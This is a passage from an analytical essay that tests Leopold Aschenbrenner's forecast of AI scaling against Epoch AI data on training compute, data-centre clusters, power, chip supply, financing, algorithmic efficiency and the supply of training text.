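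When neither method works, Epoch AI estimates the model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This method assumes that scores rise with compute, so its estimates are not evidence that they do.

Epoch AI grades each estimate by its likely error. Nine times out of ten, the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, 10 of a "likely" one and 31 of a "speculative" one. It gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the hardware and training time come from second-hand reports. A factor of 31 would put GPT-4's compute anywhere from twice GPT-3's to more than that of any known run. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, since the grade reflects whichever of a model's compute, size and training text is least certain, and the range Aschenbrenner used for GPT-4 spans only a factor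 of five. But if the estimate for GPT-4 were off by a factor of three, every later comparison would shift by half an OOM, which is a year of growth on his trend line.

### From GPT-4 to Grok 4

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. In May 2026, its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* gave the trend as 4 to 5 times a year. The later estimate equals 0.6 to 0.7 OOMs a year, faster than the half an OOM, or 3.2 times, that Aschenbrenner assumed. Over four years, compute would grow by a factor of 256 to 625 at Epoch's rate, compared with a factor of 100 at his.

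Later models are a better test of his forecast, because the trend since 2020 includes the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which he already knew about. The largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX. The figures for Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 below come from *Power & grid demand*, a website that reproduces part of Epoch AI's database. The last column starts at GPT-4's release and adds half an OOM a year.

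| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | OOMs above GPT-4 | OOMs on Aschenbrenner's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Grok 4 used 25 times GPT-4's compute and came out 28 months later, a growth rate of about 4 times a year. The largest runs were therefore slightly ahead of Aschenbrenner's path in mid-2025, though by less than the likely error in the GPT-4 estimate. OpenAI's flagship was well behind that path because the company had moved effort from pretraining to post-training. Aschenbrenner's comparison from GPT-2 to GPT-4 followed one company's flagship models. Continuing that series gives growth of half an OOM from GPT-4 to August 2025, while following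 the largest run from any company gives 1.4 OOMs.

No public estimate of training compute appears to exist for the leading closed models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI acknowledged in May that it had limited data on closed models after early 2025. Aschenbrenner's path reaches about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2026, three times Grok 4's compute, and outsiders cannot tell whether any company has trained a model that large. The trend of 4 to 5 times a year describes runs up to the middle of 2025, so applying it to 2026 is extrapolation.

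### The clusters Aschenbrenner predicted

Clusters are easier to observe than training runs, because satellites can photograph them and builders need permits. Aschenbrenner expected a cluster of roughly 100,000 H100-class chips drawing 100 megawatts (MW) in 2024, and one of a million chips drawing one gigawatt (GW) in 2026. The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip when he wrote, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision normally used in training. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a million would perform ten times that. These totals are 15 and 150 times GPT-4's compute, so the 2024 and 2026 clusters would be big enough to add 1 and 2 OOMs to it.

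Both arrived on schedule. Epoch AI converts every kind of AI chip into an equivalent number of H100s. By that measure, the first site to reach 100,000 was xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, in September 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page, xAI's second Memphis site grew from 278,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 to 1.1 million in June 2026, at an estimated cost of $35.8 billion.

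Epoch AI's latest figures, from late November 2026, put Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW of IT power, which is the electricity for the computing hardware alone. Cooling and other equipment add 20% to 50%. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 1.02 million H100-equivalents and 824 MW of IT power, and the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 818,000 H100-equivalents and 1,037 MW of IT power. Actual H100s would need more electricity because newer chips do more work per watt. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,270 with the rest of its server, so a million would need almost 1.3 GW before cooling.

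According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, the record computing capacity of a single site doubles every seven months, and the record power every ten months. Doubling every seven months means growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, or 0.52 OOMs, which is close to Aschenbrenner's half an OOM. An earlier analysis, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, or grown by a factor of 2.5 a year.

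At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could perform about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, over 200 times the compute used to train GPT-4. One site could therefore supply the 2 OOMs that Aschenbrenner thought very likely, a year before his deadline, though this doesn't show that anyone has used it this way. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor, and has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns that companies can divide a site among many users and tasks, and that its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time.

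His next cluster, with 3 OOMs more compute than GPT-4's and 10 GW of power around 2028, looks much less likely to arrive on time. The largest site Epoch AI expects by then is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, at 2.263 GW. A company could train one model across several sites, and newer chips should need less than 10 GW for the same work. Even so, the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026 had a combined 15.7 GW of IT power.

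### Where the rest of the compute goes

OpenAI says the data centres it uses had a power capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated from these figures that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in those two years, from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million, though the ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI. Yet GPT-5 used only about three times as much training compute as GPT-4.

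Serving customers accounts for much of the difference. Every answer from ChatGPT takes computing power, and OpenAI served about a billion people in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between customers and research and development (R&D) that year, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024.

A minority of R&D compute spending goes to final training runs, the ones that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion R&D compute spending in 2024. The figure was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that published accounts before selling shares in Hong Kong. The rest went to work such as testing ideas at smaller scale, generating training data with existing models, and training models that the companies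 never released.

Denain and Wu put a price on each final run by working out how many chip-hours it needed and multiplying by the hourly rent:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assumed a rent of $1.50 to $3 and a utilisation of 15% to 35% for most training, because the chips in their Chinese examples exchanged data more slowly than H100s. Some inputs are rough. One MiniMax video model, for example, accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training compute and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The shares also measure spending, which overstates the operations in experiments, because chips sit idle more often between small jobs than during a large run. But final runs would still be a minority at all three companies even if these estimates were wrong by a factor of two.

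The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much compute OpenAI might be using for final runs now. The company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half went to R&D, and a tenth of that to final runs, final runs would get $2.5 billion. At the middle of Denain and Wu's ranges (25% utilisation and a rent of $2.25), this buys about 10²⁷ FLOP, or 50 times GPT-4's compute, spread over every model the company finishes in the year. That is 1.7 OOMs above GPT-4, slightly below Aschenbrenner's path. The shares date from 2024 and 2025 and may have changed, so the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

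A company could choose to spend far more on one model. By the same arithmetic, a run with 2 OOMs more compute than GPT-4 would cost about $5 billion, a tenth of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. A run with 3 OOMs more would take the entire budget, leaving nothing for customers or experiments.

### How long a run can last

Developers have enlarged training runs partly by making them last longer. Epoch AI found that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. This cannot go on indefinitely, because a run that starts today uses today's chips and methods while better ones keep appearing. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become about 3 times as efficient each year and that chips do 1.35 times as much computing per dollar, which together increase effective computing per dollar about 4 times a year.

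Suppose a developer needs a finished model on a fixed date and has to decide how many years beforehand, T, to start training. A longer run performs more operations, in proportion to T, but starting earlier makes each one less effective, by a factor of 4.05^T. The effective compute of the run is therefore proportional to

T / 4.05^T

This is largest when T = 1 / ln 4.05, which is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's central estimate of the longest worthwhile run is also 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2. If the trend continues, the largest runs will reach this length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

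The computing power of the largest single site has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2024, and the length of training runs has grown 1.4 times a year. Multiplying these gives 4.6 times a year, within Epoch AI's estimate of 4 to 5 times for training compute, although the figures cover different periods. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow only about as fast as single sites do, unless developers link more sites together. That would still match Aschenbrenner's half an order of magnitude a year, but it would remove the lead that the largest runs had built up by 2025.

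### Power, chips and memory

So far, electricity has delayed sites by months rather than years. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* named five sites that would probably pass 1 GW of total power, including cooling, in 2026. New Carlisle, due in January, passed 1 GW by late March, judging by its later IT power figures. Colossus 2, due in February, passed it by June. Abilene, due in July, passed it in about November, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. The IT power of Meta's Prometheus, due in May, and Microsoft's site near Atlanta, due in March, suggests that both were still below 1 GW in late November.

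Builders can speed up the work by spending more. xAI powered Colossus 2 with natural gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was quicker there. Epoch AI initially projected that xAI would take 12 months to get from the start of construction to 1 GW, while other sites would take up to 3.6 years. A company that wants a larger cluster at the end of 2027 therefore needs to have already started most of the construction.

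Chip output may be a tighter limit. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024, or 0.4 OOMs. Epoch AI put the growth at roughly sixfold in 2023, when demand for H100s surged after the release of ChatGPT. There are signs of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant, and sales may have dipped only because Nvidia's next generation of chips was coming.

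High-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it from sitting idle, makes up a growing share of the chip's production cost. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* page puts memory at 63% of AI chip component costs in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. Scarcer memory would raise that share, but so would putting more memory on each chip, so the figure does not establish that a shortage is limiting production. However, rents for AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests that demand was growing faster than the supply of finished systems.

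### Money and the share left to take

The large cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026). In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies in that position have to borrow, draw on savings or raise money from shareholders to keep building.

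OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly rent their computers, are increasing their spending faster. OpenAI's $50 billion budget for 2026 is about triple what it spent in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Their combined annualised revenue also rose, from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

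Lenders have so far been willing to cover the gap. In Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Campbell Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's data centres and chips, much of it before the company's revenue rose sharply. About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than 1 GW of computers built around Google's AI chips. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent most of the guaranteed money at 5.75% and charged 8.5% on the unguaranteed part, which they would also recover last.

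Hutcheson concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. His evidence supports this for projects of about 1 GW, at least while revenue is rising and suppliers will guarantee the loans. Epoch AI estimates that 1 GW costs $38 billion to build, so the 10 GW cluster would cost about $380 billion, more than half of what all the large cloud companies planned to spend in 2026. Google guarantees rent on Anthropic's data centres, and both Google and Broadcom profit from the computers they help to finance. A fall in AI revenue would therefore reduce their sales just as the guarantees came due.

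OpenAI and Anthropic can still grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimated that the two companies together used 15% to 20% of it at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. After that, their growth would have to match the industry's. Continuing to quadruple their compute each year would then require capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Slower growth would push back the dates in any forecast that depends on compute, but companies' total stock of chips would still grow, because each year's purchases add to the chips they already run.

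## How much better algorithms stretch that compute

Aschenbrenner expected better algorithms to supply about 2 of the 5 OOMs in his forecast. That would let a developer match GPT-4 with a hundredth of its training compute by the end of 2027. Researchers measure such gains by fixing a level of performance, such as a test score, and finding the least training compute that reached it each year. They then fit a line to the decline. If a score took 10²⁴ FLOP at first and 10²³ two years later, efficiency grew tenfold in two years, or half an OOM a year.

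The method needs each model's release date, performance and training compute. Companies often keep the compute secret, and few benchmarks can be used to compare models released many years apart, because the leading models soon score close to 100%. The published estimates therefore rest on small samples, and they disagree by large factors.

### The trend Aschenbrenner extended

Image recognition has the longest public record of algorithmic progress. Aschenbrenner used a 2022 study by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu to estimate a gain of about half an OOM a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool, puts the rate from the same study at 0.4 OOMs a year, with an 80% interval of 0.24 to 0.78. Over four years, that is 1.6 OOMs with an interval of 1 to 3.1, almost the same as Aschenbrenner's range of 1 to 3.

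For language models he relied on *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an Epoch AI study of models from 2012 to 2023. The pretraining compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year and 22,000 in total. This had the same effect as doubling the available compute about every eight months, while in computer science generally, better algorithms often take one to two years to have that effect.

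The estimate's 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 64 times a year after Epoch AI updated the data, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an overview by one of the study's researchers. The calculation assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date, which is untrue. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that real progress might be as much as nine times slower. In 2025, Whitfill and two colleagues also estimated about 3 times a year, with an interval of 2 to 40.

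### Higher estimates since 2025

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round the short life of benchmarks by combining 38 of them. They placed 179 models on one scale of ability and related each model's position to its compute:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b reflects the quality of the developer's methods and data. Separating the two requires models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. The paper found enough data for only three such families, all from Meta, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

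The estimated gain from better algorithms depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a gain of 4 times a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20 times a year. A lower k means extra compute does less, so better methods must account for more of the observed progress. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. With statistical error included, their range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50 times a year.

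*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives even higher figures. It comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The team took models from 2023 to 2025 and fitted a separate line for each of 12 score levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks. The slopes ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. The median was 16, and an average that gave more weight to the lines the author trusted was about 60. Taking other research into account, the author settled on 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

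Epoch AI's overview gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and its author admits the guess might change from one day to the next. The table converts these rates to OOMs.

| Estimate | Gain per year | OOMs per year | OOMs over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's forecast | about 3 times | 0.5 | 2 (1 to 3) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times (1.5 to 64) | 0.5 (0.2 to 1.8) | 1.9 (0.7 to 7.2) |
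| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (1 to 50) | 0.8 (0 to 1.7) | 3.1 (0 to 6.8) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times (2 to 50) | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) | 4.0 (1.2 to 6.8) |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| MIRI, weighted average | about 60 times | 1.8 | 7.0 |

The newer rates are higher than Aschenbrenner's, but they include gains that he counted separately as unhobbling. His 2 OOMs cover only improvements to base models. The newer estimates compare finished models, while their compute figures mostly cover pretraining, so a gain from post-training, such as the reasoning training that spread from late 2024, looks like a saving in pretraining compute. Replacing his 2 OOMs with the 4 implied by Epoch AI's rate and then adding unhobbling therefore counts some improvements twice.

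A comparison of two OpenAI models gives a lower rate. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, released openly in 2025, with about the same compute as GPT-3, but it scores far higher on MMLU. From this, Epoch AI calculated that algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of 2 to 5 each year, or 0.3 to 0.7 OOMs.

### Catching up and moving ahead

MIRI measured how quickly developers can match a level that someone else has already reached, but Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on how quickly the best level rises. Matching is easier because the developer knows the target is reachable, may know roughly how to reach it, and can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT language model while using 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, and a laboratory with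 the best model has no better model to copy.

Developers can quickly cut the compute needed to match an earlier model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The later model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to about a 40-fold reduction per year. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) give another case in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for Llama 3.1 405B, which was no more capable. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure.

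Algorithmic progress looks faster than it is when the first model to reach a score level used more compute than it needed. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in MIRI's data to pass one of the score levels, after a very large training run. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same level with far less compute by Epoch AI's estimate, though nobody had discovered a tenfold algorithmic improvement in that week.

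Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving MIRI's result. The post's author removed both and reran the analysis. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 times a year, and the median stayed at 16. Shah withdrew the objection but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers tune newer models to the benchmarks. He agreed that 3 times a year was too low a rate for catching up.

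Progress at the frontier is harder to measure, because nobody has used the methods of 2023 with the compute of 2025. The equation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* implies that, at constant compute, better methods would add about 0.3 units of ability a year, a little over half of the 0.55 units a year by which the leading models improved. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that algorithms matter about as much as compute, although the 0.3 could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5.

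### Gains that need large training runs

Some improvements help a model of any size, while others help only with a lot of compute. Sanderson and colleagues tested examples of each on small models. The improvements they expected to work at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times. Those they expected to need scale made the smallest models worse and had roughly no net effect as the models grew. The transformer needs scale because it compares each token with every earlier one, and a small model gains little from that extra arithmetic. It also processes all the tokens in a passage at once, so a large cluster can split the work.

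Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the changes behind the 22,000-fold gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with the LSTM, a leading type of language network before the transformer, which reads a passage one token at a time. They then measured the effect of each later improvement separately on small models. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, because the benefits overlap. Published estimates for better data and other changes the team did not test bring the total to about 76 times, which leaves a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

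Scale may close most of that gap. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times to 29 times as the researchers lowered the target loss. Extending the trend, they estimate an advantage of about 77 times at 2017 training budgets and 352 times at 2023 budgets. The Chinchilla rule contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, the 2023 advantage and these two factors give a gain of about 3,400 times, or 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023. That rate would give 1.3 OOMs over four years. Measured in OOMs, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the gain.

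This makes the long trend a poor guide to the years after GPT-4, which was already a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that a modern mixture-of-experts transformer appears to gain 63% in efficiency every year over an LSTM as compute grows. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2, so the annual gain is zero. Aschenbrenner was adding OOMs on top of GPT-4, so he needed the rate of improvement over GPT-4's own methods, which can fall to zero while the trend measured from 2012 keeps rising.

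The experiments behind this argument used models with at most 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of GPT-3's size, and the team extended its curves by about five OOMs. The study also ends in 2023 and relies on other people's figures for better data. Epoch AI's overview objects that gains from scale do not easily explain why models had recently improved without much growth in training compute. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on doctoral-level science questions although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Better data is a more likely cause, and OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for their models.

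If the largest gains do need scale, the compute and algorithmic gains that Aschenbrenner adds together are not independent. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of Sanderson's team writes that the biggest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and test. A shortage of chips would then slow both. A new breakthrough could also add more than Aschenbrenner supposed. *Situational Awareness* puts the gain from one like the transformer at roughly ten times, whereas Sanderson and colleagues estimated the transformer's own gain at 20 to 50 times on 2017 translation tasks.

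### Falling prices as evidence

Because the leading laboratories no longer publish their efficiency gains, Aschenbrenner also argued from prices. His most striking example is the cost of scoring about 50% on the MATH benchmark, which he said fell 1,000-fold in less than two years. In his note, he assumed a 20-fold fall from Google's Minerva to GPT-4 and a 30-fold fall from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and cheap Google model, which together make 600-fold. Both figures are deliberately cautious, but the 20-fold fall comes largely from the 64 attempts that Minerva made at each question.

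He drew a second inference from GPT-4's release price, which was about the same as GPT-3's. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model's size grows by half as many OOMs as its effective training compute, and a larger model costs proportionally more to run. Since the price had not risen, he inferred that better algorithms had offset the higher running cost, and so accounted for about half of the growth in effective compute. He called the calculation naive. Prices also depend on chip costs, competition, and ways of serving customers more efficiently that don't improve training.

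Nor does a customer pay only for the price of a token:

cost of a task = price per token × tokens used

Newer models often write out long working before they answer. Alibaba charged about as much per token for Qwen3-30B-A3B as for the older Qwen2.5-72B, but the newer model used so many more tokens that it cost more to run. MIRI estimated that the price per token for a given score fell about 82-fold a year. *The Price of Progress*, another 2025 paper led by Hans Gundlach, accounts for the number of tokens used and estimates a 5- to 10-fold fall a year. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, also cites a 2026 estimate of a 13-fold fall a year for reasoning, mathematics and science benchmarks.

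Gundlach's team then tried to isolate the contribution of algorithms by looking only at open models, to limit the effect of competition, and dividing out the falling cost of hardware. The remaining price drop was about threefold a year, which matches Aschenbrenner's half an OOM much better than the raw prices do. But this is the cost of running models at a fixed score, so it reflects how fast existing abilities become cheaper. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if better chips and algorithms together cut the cost to a quarter each year, a job that some model can already do with $1 billion of computing would take about $250,000 in six years.

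## Whether larger pretraining still pays

More chips and better algorithms improve a base model only if the developer also has enough text to train it on. Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run with 100 times the compute needs ten times the text, and the web does not grow that fast. Aschenbrenner warned in Situational Awareness that unless developers found something new, "we'd plateau". Five months later, news reports suggested that the plateau had begun.

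### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated the supply of text on the indexed web for Epoch AI in *Will we run out of data?*, which they later revised with figures for 2024. They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds some 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes. Their central estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, and they estimated that the supply grows by at most 10% a year.

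Villalobos and colleagues judged that only 10% to 40% of the available web text, or roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens, would be good enough to train on. Allowing for training on the same text several times, they estimated an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. That is more than ten times the 30 trillion that Aschenbrenner gave for Common Crawl after removing duplicates, but it counts repeated training and includes pages that Common Crawl misses.

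The largest training sets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. If that continued, models would use the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. Training on all of it would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 3.4 OOMs more than GPT-4, which is beyond the 2 to 3 OOMs that Aschenbrenner expected by the end of 2027. But if developers used five times as many tokens per parameter to get a smaller and cheaper model, the text would run out about a year earlier, at 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is within his range.

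Other sources of human writing would not delay the shortage by much. Social media and messaging apps might each hold about a quadrillion tokens, but the text is split among rival companies, much of it is private, and using it all would add only about a year and a half. Paying people to write would be slow and expensive, since ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Data on some subjects will also run short before others. Aschenbrenner estimated that all the public code on GitHub, the main code-sharing site, amounts to low trillions of tokens.

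### Training on the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how much repeated text is worth. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes through 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They summarised their results in a formula:

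D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R / R*))

- U is the number of different tokens.
- R is the number of extra passes after the first.
- R* is a fitted constant, about 15.
- D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect.

Training on the same text four times is about as useful as training once on 3.7 times as much fresh text, and 16 passes are equivalent to 10.5 times as much. Going from 16 passes to 32 doubles the compute but raises the effective amount of text by only about a third, to 14.1 times the original. More passes can never raise it above 16 times. Aschenbrenner's remark that the benefit is almost gone after 16 passes is based on this research.

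In that formula, extra passes can become useless but never harmful, though later experiments gave a less favourable result. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared models trained on repeated text with models trained only on fresh text. In a second pass, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. At around 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after about five passes. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass through the same text.

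Chai and Xiong also found that, for a fixed amount of text, the best number of passes over it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Beyond a certain point, using more compute on the same text raised the loss, whether it went into a larger model or more passes. However, leading models are hundreds of times larger than any they trained, and nobody has published such a test at that scale.

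Better training methods can get a little more out of the same text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added a training task in which the model predicts the next token with some earlier tokens hidden at random. They estimated that this was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

The table shows how soon models trained on 20 tokens per parameter would have to repeat data. The 100 trillion tokens in the last column is roughly the middle of the range that Villalobos and colleagues give for usable data.

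| Training compute | Text needed | Passes through 30 trillion tokens | Passes through 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP (GPT-4.5's estimated compute) | 37 trillion | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP (2 OOMs above GPT-4) | 82 trillion | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP (3 OOMs above GPT-4) | 258 trillion | 8.6 | 2.6 |

A developer could therefore train with 2 OOMs more compute than GPT-4 and lose little from repeating text. With 3 OOMs more, the smaller supply would need almost nine passes. By Muennighoff's formula, these are equivalent to about seven passes of fresh text, but by Chai and Xiong's measure the average repeated token would be worth less than half a fresh one. A shortage of text is also a poor explanation for any disappointment in 2024, because the largest runs then needed little more than one pass. A shortage of good text, or of text on particular subjects such as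 code, could have come sooner.

### Text written by models

Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is text written by existing models. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues considered this close to the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl.

The harder problem with synthetic data is whether a model can learn anything new from it. A model trained on another model's writing also picks up that model's mistakes and gaps. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which repeated training on model output made the models' text more uniform and less realistic, and others in which mixing in human writing reduced the damage. In 2024 they called the evidence mixed but still considered synthetic data one of the most promising ways around the shortage of human-written text.

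Synthetic data has worked best in subjects where a computer can check the answer. AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's geometry program, learned entirely from synthetic attempts at geometry problems. The check adds information the model did not have by separating correct attempts from wrong ones, so the developer can train on the correct ones alone. Mathematics, programming and games allow this kind of checking. A historical essay or a business plan has no similar test, so synthetic data may make models even better at checkable subjects without helping much in others.

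Aschenbrenner hoped synthetic data would do more than replace human text. Most pretraining compute goes to poor web pages, so he suggested that using the same compute entirely on excellent text, such as worked solutions to hard science problems, could produce a much better model than GPT-4. He offered this as an intuition, without measurements. He also expected the laboratories' methods to diverge, since whoever solved the problem would keep the solution secret. This secrecy has made it difficult for outsiders to judge how far synthetic data has replaced human text.

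### The disappointing runs of late 2024

In November 2024 Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows* that the models behind products such as ChatGPT seemed to be improving more slowly. Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* summarises a Bloomberg report published within days of that article. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI had trained a model called Orion that beat GPT-4 by less than its engineers expected, a coming version of Google's Gemini had also fallen short of expectations, and Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus.

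Orion was trained partly on synthetic data from GPT-4 and from o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Orion model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, an OpenAI employee worried that Orion would resemble those older models.

In the Reuters article *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, Hu and Tong (2024) cited three people who described delays and disappointing results at the major laboratories. Some of the causes had little to do with scaling laws. Hardware can fail during a large run, power shortages had interrupted training, and researchers may not know how good a model is until the run ends months later.

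All these reports relied on unnamed insiders and compared the models with unpublished expectations. Engineers could have been disappointed because a run went wrong, because good text was scarce, or because they had expected too much. The reports therefore don't establish that prediction error had stopped falling at the rate the scaling formulas predict. They do show that several companies were struggling at the same time, so a single failed run is an unlikely explanation.

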